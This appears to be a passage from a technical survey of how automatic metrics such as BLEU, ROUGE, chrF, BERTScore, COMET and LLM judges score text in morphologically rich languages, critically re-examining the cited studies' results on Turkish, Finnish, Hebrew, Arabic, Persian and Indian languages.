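An English writer who wants to put the book first has to write "The book was read by Ali". That also lowers the score, but it keeps the word pair "the book" intact, and English writers have less reason to change the word order.

Reordering lowers the scores of longer sentences less, because moving a phrase only breaks the n-grams at its edges. Kalyani, Kumud and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation and Ranking of Machine Translated Output in Hindi Language*, give several arrangements of a nine-word Hindi sentence about Sita eating a cut apple from the cupboard. In one, "Sita" moves from the beginning to just before the verb. All the words still match, as do six of the eight pairs, four of the seven triples and three of the six runs of four. The BLEU score drops from 1 to 0.68, although the translation is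 still perfectly good.

The statistics in the same paper are less convincing. On its Hindi test set, 46% of word pairs matched the reference, but only 31% of triples and 14% of runs of four did. Kalyani and colleagues attribute the decline to Hindi's free word order, but longer sequences match less often in every language, and the paper gives no English figures for comparison. They also favour a Hindi version of METEOR, a score that can match stems and synonyms, partly because its average of 0.44 was closer to the average human mark of 0.69 than BLEU's 0.14 was. Having a closer average doesn't show whether a score ranks the better of two translations higher.

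### Long words and single mistakes

Word-overlap scores also penalise small mistakes more heavily in languages that express a lot in each word. Inuktitut, spoken in northern Canada, is an extreme case. *Qimirruvita* means "are we looking at" and combines a verb stem with the ending *-vita*, "are we". A translation system that picks the right verb but the wrong person gets no credit for the word, just as if it had chosen an unrelated verb. In English, the same mistake would make only one of the four words wrong.

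Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, trained translation systems on the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature. Counting words and punctuation marks, the English sentences average almost 16 items and their Inuktitut counterparts just over 8. Translation into English scored 27.7 out of 100 on BLEU, and translation into Inuktitut scored 17.8. On chrF the scores were almost equal, at 47.1 and 46.7.

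That is consistent with BLEU penalising Inuktitut endings too harshly, but it doesn't prove it. Schwartz and colleagues warn against comparing scores across target languages, and they had no human ratings. When they split the words into smaller pieces before scoring, which should have reduced any such penalty, the BLEU gap widened from 9.9 to 15.8 points. The case for chrF is stronger in Finnish. They note that in a 2018 comparison, chrF agreed with human ratings of Finnish translations better than other scores did.

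### When lemmatising hides who did what

Lemmatising both texts before counting would remove the problem of endings, as it does for short answers, but in a sentence the endings may be the only sign of who did what. For example, "Köpek adamı ısırdı" and "Adamı köpek ısırdı" both mean "the dog bit the man", but "Köpeği adam ısırdı" means "the man bit the dog". If the first sentence is the reference, lemmatising makes the third identical to it.

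| Score | Correct answer, as written | Correct answer, lemmatised | Reversed meaning, as written | Reversed meaning, lemmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |

With the words as written, the correct answer scores clearly higher than the reversed sentence on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but almost the same on chrF. After lemmatisation, the reversed sentence gets the maximum score on every metric and scores higher than the correct answer on all but ROUGE-1, where they tie.

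English has a version of this problem even without a lemmatiser. "The man bit the dog" scores 1 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2 against "the dog bit the man". Turkish case endings therefore protect against this error, as long as the program keeps them. By default, Google's widely used rouge_score package doesn't keep them intact, because it treats every character other than a to z and the digits as a space. This deletes the final *-ı* of "adamı" and breaks "köpeği" into "k", "pe" and "i", which raises the reversed sentence's ROUGE-1 score from 0.33 to 0.73.

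On ordinary summaries, lemmatising nevertheless seems to help. Baykara and Güngör, in *Morphosyntactic Evaluation for Text Summarization in Morphologically Rich Languages*, took 50 Turkish news articles, had two models summarise each, and asked two native speakers to mark every summary from 1 to 10. For one of the models, the correlation with the human marks changed as follows:

| Score | Words as written | Lemmatised |
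|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.770 | 0.831 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.750 | 0.795 |
| BLEU | 0.649 | 0.671 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| BERTScore | 0.800 | 0.775 |

BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, did worse on lemmas, probably because its network was trained on normal sentences. chrF gained almost nothing, as expected, because it already gives credit for a shared stem. The differences are small for a sample of 50 articles, where sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.86 around a correlation of 0.77.

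The correlations are also high for a reason unrelated to Turkish. The two speakers rated how well each summary agreed with the reference, without seeing the article, and ROUGE measures something close to that. A good summary that included different facts from those in the reference would have scored badly with both the speakers and ROUGE.

Baykara and Güngör consider lemma matching too permissive and tried a compromise that counts the lemma and its endings as separate units. This raised BLEU's correlation to 0.768. However, the ending of *tutsağı* ("the prisoner", as object) can match the ending of *gardiyanı* ("the guard", as object) although the nouns differ. The variants that allowed such false matches still mostly agreed better with people than those designed to prevent them. Few news summaries reverse who did what, so a correlation over 50 of them can't show how such reversals affect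 a score.

Another option is to grade grammar separately from content. *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (Pratapa, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduces L'AMBRE, a score that needs no reference. A program called a parser works out which words in a sentence belong together, and the score is the share of applicable grammar rules that the text obeys. For example, a faulty German sentence about reading long books breaks two of the seven applicable rules, both concerning agreement, and scores 0.71.

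This would catch a summary made of bare lemmas, which lemmatised overlap would pass. It wouldn't catch an error like "the man bit the dog", because that sentence is grammatical. It also needs parsers that can detect wrong forms, and ordinary parsers did this poorly. Their accuracy on deliberately altered words fell by more than 30% in Czech, Greek and Turkish, so Pratapa and colleagues had to retrain them on faulty text.

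### Eight languages of four types

Mondshine and colleagues, whose study won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, compared these scores across types of morphology. They chose two languages of each type:

- isolating, with mostly one morpheme per word: Chinese and Yoruba
- agglutinative: Japanese and Turkish
- low-fusional: Spanish and Ukrainian
- high-fusional: Arabic and Hebrew

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarised 400 news articles per language. Human ratings had clustered together in an earlier trial, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries. They replaced words with their lemmas or shuffled sentences to reduce coherence, and swapped names or inserted an irrelevant sentence to reduce completeness. Thirty-six raters supplied about 20,000 annotations. The counts by language add up to 11,500, so the larger figure presumably includes separate ratings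 for coherence and completeness.

The table gives the correlations with human marks for coherence. MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares word embeddings, and COMET is a network trained on human ratings of translations.

| Score | Isolating | Agglutinative | Low-fusional | High-fusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
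| ROUGE-L, words split into pieces | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.30 |
| BLEU, lemmatised | – | – | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| chrF | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.46 |
| MoverScore | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore, multilingual model | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore, single-language model | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| COMET | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

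The last column shows that, in Arabic and Hebrew taken together, people gave lower marks to summaries that shared more words with the reference. Lemmatising reversed this relationship. Completeness showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.20 for ROUGE-1 and −0.38 for chrF. BLEU's correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.40 when it used lemmas. Mondshine and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to rich morphology. They recommend trained scores such as COMET or, for anyone who keeps using n-grams in fusional languages, splitting words into smaller units first.

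Turkish had the highest ROUGE-1 correlation of the eight languages, 0.33, compared with 0.09 in Chinese and 0.12 in Yoruba. This suggests that inflection in general doesn't cause low correlations. Mondshine and colleagues call the advantage of agglutinative languages surprising and suspect that poor Yoruba summaries played a part. However, a high correlation within Turkish doesn't rule out a bias against the language as a whole.

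The Japanese results add little evidence about agglutinative languages. They rest on 188 annotations, compared with 2,200 for Turkish and the study's minimum of 400 items. Even if each annotation concerned a different summary, a correlation of 0.25 from so few could reflect a true value from about 0.11 to 0.38. The paper also attributes all the Japanese marks to a single rater but reports an agreement of 0.61 between raters, which would require at least two raters.

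### Why the Arabic and Hebrew figures are so low

The appendix gives the correlations for each language separately, and they tell a different story:

| Score (coherence) | Arabic | Hebrew | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| BLEU | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| chrF | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| COMET | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

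No score has a negative correlation in Arabic. For BLEU and chrF, the correlation for both languages combined is lower than for either language alone. This can happen only if the two languages have different averages, and the mean human mark for coherence was 2.6 in Arabic and 3.8 in Hebrew.

In an invented example, two Arabic summaries have chrF scores of 40 and 50 and human marks of 2 and 3, while two Hebrew ones have chrF scores of 20 and 30 and marks of 3.5 and 4. In each language the better summary has the higher chrF, so both correlations are 1. Across all four summaries the correlation is −0.53, because the Arabic ones have higher chrF scores and lower marks. A difference of this kind must explain much of the −0.46 for chrF. It may come from stricter Arabic raters or worse Arabic summaries, and has nothing to do with how chrF handles endings. Pooling distorts other columns too. For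 example, chrF's correlation was 0.22 in Japanese and 0.31 in Turkish, but 0.09 for the two together.

The paper's figures for the Hebrew marks are also inconsistent with its scale from 1 to 4. It reports a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.1, but with that mean the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.75. Either the table contains an error or the Hebrew raters used a longer scale, which would have exaggerated the difference between the two languages' averages.

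That leaves a negative correlation in one language. *HeSum* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, also found a negative correlation, about −0.16, between ROUGE and human marks for Hebrew summaries. In that study, a model called mLongT5 got higher ROUGE scores, while GPT models got higher marks from people. Combining two such groups of summaries can produce a negative correlation, just as combining two languages can. *HeSum* suggests mainly that ROUGE favours summaries that stay close to the source text, which could happen in any language, and secondarily that it penalises changes in word form and word order.

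Software may also partly explain the negative correlations in Hebrew. The appendix to the eight-language study lists special packages for the versions of ROUGE that split words, and the SummEval toolkit for the remaining scores. SummEval was built around English and runs the original ROUGE program, one of the versions that discard non-Latin letters. If the plain ROUGE scores came from SummEval, they were based on little more than the numbers and Latin-script names in the Hebrew summaries. That would explain why ROUGE-L's correlation rose from −0.26 to 0.46 in Hebrew when the text was first split by a multilingual tokenizer, which uses letter statistics rather than grammar. In Arabic, the same step raised the correlation only from 0.06 to 0.09. The software can't be the whole explanation, because chrF keeps Hebrew letters and its correlation was also negative.

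The effect of lemmatising is just as uneven. It raised ROUGE-L from −0.26 to 0.42 in Hebrew and from 0.06 to 0.09 in Arabic, but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.29 in Turkish. Arabic and Hebrew build words in similar ways, so an effect of morphology should have appeared in both, unless the Arabic lemmatiser was much worse or disagreement between the Arabic raters obscured it.

The deliberate damage complicates these comparisons. Chinese, Japanese and Yoruba had no lemmatiser, so Mondshine and colleagues deleted random words and changed conjunctions in those languages instead of replacing words with lemmas. If a score did better in Turkish than in Chinese, the damage in Turkish may simply have been easier to detect. Lemmatised BLEU gives a summary the same score before and after its words are replaced by lemmas, provided the lemmatiser works properly, so better detection of that damage doesn't explain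 why its correlation rose to 0.30.

The study didn't include English, so it can't show that word-overlap scores work worse in inflected languages than in English. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of English summaries written in the models' own words, so the ROUGE-1 correlations of 0.18 in Spanish and 0.09 in Ukrainian are not unusually low.

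### The neural scores in the same study

COMET's scores correlated best with human marks for coherence in both kinds of fusional language, although its developers had trained it to grade translations. Its correlation of 0.35 for high-fusional languages is still modest, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in human marks. That figure comes mainly from Hebrew, where the correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.10 for Arabic and 0.01 for Yoruba.

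The amount of training text had no consistent effect. COMET's correlation for coherence was higher in the languages the study classed as well supplied (0.32) than in the others (0.18), but its correlation for completeness was lower (0.13 compared with 0.24).

Gemini 1.0 Pro was a weak judge. Its coherence scores correlated with human scores at 0.23 in Japanese and 0.19 in Spanish, but only 0.08 in Turkish, 0.03 in Arabic and −0.10 in Hebrew. The model dates from 2023, and it had written half of the summaries it was grading.

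## Comparing meanings with embeddings and trained metrics

"Helsinki" and "Helsingissä" are spelled differently but name the same city, so a grader that compares meanings should accept one for the other. Embedding metrics are meant to do this by comparing the texts' embeddings (vectors). For accurate grading, their scores have to reflect endings that change the answer but not endings that don't.

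### From an inflected word to a similarity score

Before the neural network computes these vectors, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into subwords, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Because the vocabulary consists mainly of strings that were frequent in the training text, a common English word is usually one piece, while a rare Finnish form may become several. The cuts often miss the boundaries between morphemes. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested a tokeniser trained on balanced amounts of text in several languages. The tokeniser split Arabic words into 1.97 pieces on average and English words into 1.53. On a measure of how well the cuts match morpheme boundaries, Arabic scored 0.10 and English 0.42.

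The network then computes a vector for each piece, taking the surrounding text into account. The Hungarian *fogat* can therefore get one vector in a sentence about dentists and another in a sentence about carriages. To compare whole texts, the program combines the vectors of each text into one, often by averaging, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

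BERTScore keeps the pieces separate. If the answer has *m* pieces *a* and the reference has *n* pieces *r*, its formulas, as given in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), are:

P = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, rⱼ)

R = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aᵢ, rⱼ)

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The metric pairs each piece of one text with the closest piece in the other, regardless of position. "Kitabı Ali okudu" should therefore lose few points when compared with "Ali kitabı okudu", even though the pair scored 0 on ROUGE-2.

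Raw BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale because even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors. *COMPASS* (2026) explains that users can rescale the scores against a baseline from a large text collection. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't fix cases where the metric ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

COMET adds a stage of training on human ratings. It converts a source sentence, its translation and a reference translation into vectors, then uses them to predict the rating a person would give. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the training ratings came from WMT, an annual translation competition. COMET can learn that one small ending ruins a translation if the training data contains such cases and the raters penalised them. BERTScore has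 no such training, so its result depends entirely on how similar the vectors already are.

### Endings that reverse the meaning

Turkish *geldim* means "I came" and *gelmedim* means "I did not come". The syllable *-me-* inside the verb marks the negation, where English uses a separate word. An invented example shows why this might matter for BERTScore. Suppose the reference is *dün gelmedim* ("I did not come yesterday"), the answer is *dün geldim* ("I came yesterday"), and the tokeniser splits them into *dün, gel, medim* and *dün, gel, dim*. If the matching pieces have similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, BERTScore is 0.91, even though the answer contradicts the reference.

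Suppose the English reference answer is "I did not come yesterday" and the model answers "I came yesterday", which has no close match for "did" or "not". If the best matches for those two words score only 0.70 and 0.50, while "I", "come" and "yesterday" score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, precision is 0.94, recall is 0.81 and F1 is 0.87. The same mistake would lower the score less in Turkish, because the negation is not a separate token. This is an untested hypothesis, and with other similarity scores the result could be reversed.

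*BLiMPPI* (2026), which tests language models on words like "ever" that usually need a negation, gives a real example of these awkward cuts. Goldfish, a small model, splits both *duymadı* ("did not hear") and *duymayı* ("hearing", as object) after *duyma*, so the first piece is the same whether or not the verb is negated. It got 62.7% of the Turkish items right, compared with 74.5% in Czech and 89.3% in Persian, which both negate with a prefix. Larger models averaged 98.4% on the easier Turkish items, so they can evidently detect the suffix. However, the test had language models choose between sentences, and embedding models may behave differently.

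Embedding metrics handle negation poorly in English too. *MedMeta* (2026) had six model set-ups draw medical conclusions from research summaries, and then from versions with negated findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions had a BERTScore of 0.855 against the reference with the true findings and 0.845 with the negated ones. Four of the six set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated findings. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) expect the same problem in Czech, where *chodí* ("goes") and *nechodí* ("does not go") differ only by a prefix, but they didn't measure it.

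*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements, testing 17 embedding models in more than 275 languages. Each test pairs an English sentence, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", with a false copy, such as "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". Other false copies swap who did what to whom, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general term. The model has to place a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the false copy, so guessing would score 50%.

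Negation was the easiest of the four changes on average. On one set of translations into 200 languages, the best model overall chose correctly in 94.5% of the negation pairs and 88.2% of the role swaps. gte-multilingual-base, a widely used model from Alibaba, scored 84.9% and 80.6%. Role swaps, which in Turkish or Russian may depend on a single case ending, are therefore a greater worry than negation.

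The test can't show whether a model would detect the negation in *gelmedim*, though, because Michail and colleagues made all the changes on the English side. The false copy adds an English "not" while the Turkish translation stays the same, so the model seldom has to detect a Turkish negative suffix. The test also checks only which sentence is closer. A grader with a threshold of 0.85 would accept a false answer that scored 0.90, even if the true one scored 0.95.

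Accuracy was lower in languages whose text broke into more pieces, with a correlation of −0.79 on the same translations. But it was almost as strongly correlated with the amount of training text in a language, at 0.77. Romansh, a small Romance language of Switzerland, has no case endings on its nouns, yet its six written forms broke into the most pieces and had the lowest accuracy in a set of 61 languages and varieties. So text can break into many pieces because a language is rare, as well as because its words have many endings.

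Embeddings, like lemmatisers, also involve a trade-off between ignoring differences in word endings and detecting them. *Morpheus* (2026), a Turkish system whose training pulls all forms of a root together, was good at recognising words with the same root but did worse at distinguishing cases and telling singular from plural. Its vectors would be better for grading answers about which city someone lives in than answers about where a train is heading.

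Training examples can help embedding models distinguish a statement from its negation. *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (2026) includes a Turkish set meant to teach the model that *bağırdı* ("shouted") is close to *seslendi* ("called out") but far from *seslenmedi* ("did not call out"). The same sets would make a good test of graders. Researchers could count how many of the negated sentences pass the threshold, then repeat the count with English translations.

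### Three ways of grading Persian answers

Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, applied embeddings to short answers in Persian. They used three sets of questions:

- the 500 Persian questions from BLEND, about everyday life
- 592 short stories that test knowledge of Iranian culture, for example by asking which drum a family is playing at New Year
- 535 questions about social norms, such as what people customarily do about prices in a bazaar

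The answers came from fifteen models: four closed, five with downloadable weights, and six that their developers had adapted to Persian. The embedding model was maux-gte-persian-v3, a Persian version of the gte-multilingual-base model that Michail and colleagues tested. An answer passed if any sentence in it had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to any reference.

In a further variant, a program cleaned up each answer before the comparison. It unified Persian and Arabic digits and letters, removed vowel marks and very common words, and split lists at words such as "and". The other graders were exact match, which used BLEND's lemmatisation, and GPT-5 as a judge. These are some of the scores on BLEND, in per cent:

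| Model | Exact match | GPT-5 as judge | Embeddings | Embeddings after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.6 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.3 | 31.1 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 25.0 | 23.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| PersianLLaMA 13B | 21.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

GPT-5's score rose 12.6 points when embeddings and clean-up replaced exact match. The clean-up accounts for only about one of those points. The embedding grader may have raised the score by accepting correct answers that exact match had rejected, or by accepting wrong ones.

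To find out, three annotators from the research team marked 70 of GPT-5's answers. The embedding grader agreed with the majority of them 95.1% of the time (kappa 0.384), and the GPT-5 judge 82.4% of the time (kappa 0.244). Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that embeddings reflect human judgment better. But the published percentages and kappas are enough to work out the individual errors, and they give a less flattering picture. They fit 61 answers for the embedding grader and 68 for the judge:

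| | Embeddings | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 0 of 57 | 9 of 62 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

The embedding grader rejected only one of the 61 answers. It agreed with the annotators on 58, while a grader that accepted everything would have agreed on 57 (93.4%). The sample therefore supports the claim that embeddings avoid false rejections. The grader accepted three of the four wrong answers, but four are far too few to measure how often it accepts wrong answers.

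The sample also seems to have been easier than the benchmark. The embedding grader accepted 98% of the sampled answers but about 85% of all of GPT-5's answers. A random sample would be very unlikely to differ this much. The annotators often disagreed, with kappas between 0.205 and 0.300, though kappa is bound to be low when nearly all the answers are correct.

Phi-4's scores are the strongest sign that the embedding grader accepted wrong answers. It passed about 73% of Phi-4's answers, while exact match and the judge each passed about a quarter. If that 73% were all correct, and the judge wrongly rejected 9 in 62 of them, as it did in the human check, the judge would have passed at least 62% of Phi-4's answers, not 23.5%. Either the judge wrongly rejected a far larger share of correct answers from Phi-4 than from GPT-5, or the embedding grader accepted many wrong answers. If Phi-4 wrote longer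 answers, that could have raised its embedding score, because each extra sentence is another chance to pass the threshold. Nobody marked Phi-4's answers by hand, so we don't know how much each error contributed.

The SemEval organisers refused to compare answers by meaning because similar answers can still be wrong, an objection that therefore matters more for weak models than for strong ones. A lenient grader has few wrong answers to accept when over 90% are correct, but it can raise the score greatly when most are wrong. GPT-5's lead over Phi-4 was 48 points by exact match but under 13 by embeddings. Comparisons between languages would be distorted in the same way, since a model usually gives more wrong answers in the language it knows less well.

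Some of the paper's numbers need explaining before anyone relies on them. PersianLLaMA scored higher by exact match than by embeddings, although identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1. The graders may have received differently processed texts. On the two other sets of questions, the embedding score before clean-up is exactly 5.000 points above the judge's score for 29 of the 30 results and exactly 6.000 points above it for the other. Independent graders wouldn't produce this pattern, and 5% of 592 questions isn't a whole number. The BLEND scores show no constant difference, but some, including Phi-4's, don't correspond to a whole number of answers either.

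Even if the numbers were sound, the Persian results would provide little evidence about Finnish, because most of the answers are lightly inflected nouns and the clean-up deals mainly with spelling. Iranmanesh and colleagues also note that the embedding model was trained on formal Persian and may do worse on colloquial answers.

### BERTScore in Indian languages and Czech

*Revisiting Evaluation of Question Answering Systems in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Kumar, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) examined longer answers, averaging about 26 words or word pieces, in Assamese, Dogri, Hindi, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit and Sindhi. BERTScore gave all ten models an average between 0.80 and 0.88, although they ranged from GPT-4.1 to much weaker systems. Average BLEU and ROUGE-L scores clustered near zero, between 0.001 and 0.068, and many individual answers scored zero.

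Two annotators rated 800 answers, 20 for each language from each of five models. The automatic scores correlated only moderately with their marks:

| Score | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B as judge | 0.28 |
| BLEU | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 |
| LRM²QAS (proposed) | 0.49 |

Kumar and colleagues translated all the answers and references into English before scoring, so the metrics' handling of Indian word endings cannot explain the weak results. They also used BERTScore without rescaling, which explains much of the bunching in the scores. Scores for *MedMeta*'s English conclusions fell in a similar band, from 0.83 to 0.855. On two English question sets, where human markers had only marked answers right or wrong, BERTScore's correlations were lower still, at 0.31 and 0.14.

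The proposed score, LRM²QAS, multiplies four parts, each raised to a power that sets its weight:

- similarity between the pieces of the reference and the answer, as in BERTScore's recall
- coverage of the reference's separate facts, with more weight for those relevant to the question
- the share of numbers that the two texts have in common
- similarity between the answer and a sentence from the context

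Because the parts are multiplied, a near-zero value in one pulls down the whole score, however high the others are. This addresses the objection about similar but wrong answers. If the reference has 1952 and an otherwise identical answer has 1957, the third part is zero, and so is the total. When a model named Bangalore instead of Chennai as the "Detroit of India", LRM²QAS scored the answer 0.096.

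The evidence for the combination is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The fourth part alone correlated with human marks at 0.54, better than the full score. According to the published algorithm, the "context" this part uses for the Indian languages consists of sentences from the question, so it gives higher scores to answers that resemble the question, whether or not they are true. The number check correlated at only 0.07. Kumar and colleagues also tuned the weights on the available datasets, so the advantage may shrink on new questions.

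Factual accuracy made up only 30% of the human marks, with the rest for relevance, clarity, language and conciseness. For Assamese, Manipuri and Sindhi, the annotators read English translations. One Assamese question was about how Hamlet's father died. The model answered that he died from a poisoned drink, while the reference says his brother poured poison into his ear. The annotators gave the answer 98 out of 100, and LRM²QAS gave it 0.495. The lower mark looks more reasonable because the answer got the manner of death wrong.

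Makaiová and colleagues tested BERTScore on Czech itself. Four systems extracted factual claims from 60 comments on news articles, and BERTScore compared these with claims that a person had extracted. Annotators separately chose the better of two sets of claims. When the researchers told the systems how many claims to find, the results were:

| System | BERTScore | Edit similarity | Human votes |
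|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | 52.0 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 with context | 84.0 | 52.5 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.4 | 42.2 | 20 |

BERTScore ranked the clearly weakest system last but put the annotators' third choice first. Edit similarity, which only compares letters, also ranked the weakest system last, and its top choice matched the annotators'. With 60 comments, the small differences between the top systems could be due to chance, but the embeddings showed no clear advantage over comparing spelling.

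### COMET and word endings

If rich morphology weakened COMET, it should agree less with people in Tamil and Malayalam, which are agglutinative, than in Hindi. The opposite happened in Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, which used 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages:

| Language | Average COMET score | Agreement with people | Agreement in Latin script |
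|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Agreement here is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the translations rather than their exact scores. Relative to English, Tamil text in its own script broke into more pieces per word than Hindi, yet COMET did better at ranking the Tamil translations. A wider range of quality among the Tamil translations could explain part of this, since large differences are easier to rank. Even so, the results don't support the idea that long chains of suffixes prevent COMET from ranking translations well.

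For the last column, Salvin and Hingmire rewrote the translations and references in Latin letters, leaving the words and their endings the same. Agreement fell in every language, most of all in Tamil, where the number of pieces per word rose by 78%. The grammar hadn't changed, so the loss must come from the unfamiliar spelling and the way it splits into pieces. The conversion makes some mistakes, and nobody rated the romanised text separately, but simpler scores such as chrF lost much less agreement on the same text.

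The scores weren't comparable between languages, despite good agreement within each one. For one English sentence about hydrogen ions, human raters found no errors in either the Malayalam or the Hindi translation, but COMET gave the Malayalam one 95.6 and the Hindi one 33.0. Salvin and Hingmire attribute such gaps mainly to script, noting that the 14-point difference between the Gujarati and Hindi averages shrank to 2.3 when the text was written in Latin letters. However, COMET had also become worse at telling good translations from bad, which could have reduced the gap. The averages may also partly reflect real differences in translation quality.

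*XQ-MEval* (2026) controlled for quality by inserting the same number of serious errors into correct translations in nine languages, including German, Japanese and Sinhala. GPT-4o wrote the errors and native speakers checked them. COMET and similar metrics scored equally damaged translations differently depending on the language, and as errors were added, scores fell faster in some languages than in others. Rich morphology can't be the general explanation, because the nine languages include Chinese and Vietnamese, which have almost no inflection.

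Both papers propose adjusting the scores so that their distribution is similar in every language. The version by Salvin and Hingmire replaces each score with the one at the same rank in a shared distribution. This raised the correlation with human ratings across all languages and both scripts from 0.300 to 0.399, without changing the order within each language. But it assumes that the translations are equally good in every language, so if the Hindi ones are worse, the adjustment hides the difference.

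Other recent checks suggest that COMET works adequately for Tamil. In *VakyArth* (2026), which tests how models translate implied meaning, COMET's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a Tamil speaker's marks, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for the newer metrics XCOMET and MetricX. These correlations are based on 23 Tamil items, each translated by four models of very different strength, and a single rater's marks.

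*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), by the organisers of the WMT competition, provides indirect evidence for heavily inflected European languages. It reports how closely five automatic metrics, two of them LLM judges, agreed with one another. Correlations between pairs of metrics ranged from 0.52 to 0.79 for translations from Czech into Ukrainian, from 0.40 to 0.73 for Czech into German, and from −0.01 to 0.62 for English into Bhojpuri, an Indian language with little written text online. Metrics can agree and all be wrong, but their disagreement here follows the scarcity of data rather than the number of word endings.

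## Whether LLM judges can tell right from wrong in these languages

An LLM judge can follow an instruction about which differences matter, so in principle it can accept a wrong word ending on one question and penalise it on another. How well it does this depends on its proficiency in the language.

### From the word form to the verdict

Suppose a Finnish benchmark asks where Liisa moved to, and its developers give a judge this prompt:

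> Question: Minne Liisa muutti?
>
> Reference answer: Thaimaahan
>
> Answer to grade: Liisa muutti Thaimaaseen.
>
> Does the answer give the same information as the reference? Ignore grammar and spelling mistakes unless they change the meaning. Reply with one word: correct or incorrect.

The Finnish for "to Thailand" is *Thaimaahan*. *Thaimaaseen* is a mistake that follows the pattern of *Lontooseen* ("to London"), but any Finn would understand it. A judge following this prompt should mark it correct.

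The judge first has to recognise the country in *Thaimaaseen*, even though its tokeniser may split the word somewhere other than between the stem and the ending. This is easy with a famous name and harder with a rare word. The judge is also given the question, unlike a lemmatiser that processes the answer alone, and this context can resolve an ambiguous form such as Hungarian *fogat*.

The judge then has to work out what the word means, including what its ending adds. A judge that recognises Thailand but ignores the ending will also accept "Liisa muutti Thaimaasta", which means "Liisa moved *from* Thailand".

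A judge can interpret an answer correctly and still compare it wrongly with the reference. If the benchmark lists the dictionary form, "Thaimaa", an overly literal judge may reject "Thaimaahan" because it looks different. A judge may also ignore the reference and grade by what it learned in training.

Finally, the judge must follow the instruction about grammar. Here it should ignore the mistake, but it may reject the answer anyway. If the prompt had asked it to grade the quality of the Finnish, the same answer should lose points, but a judge that doesn't notice the mistake will give it full marks.

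A single verdict doesn't show which of these steps worked. A judge that accepts *Thaimaaseen* may have detected the mistake and allowed it, or it may have processed only the first half of the word. Testing it on *Thaimaasta* as well would help distinguish these cases, because only a judge that ignores the second half would accept both.

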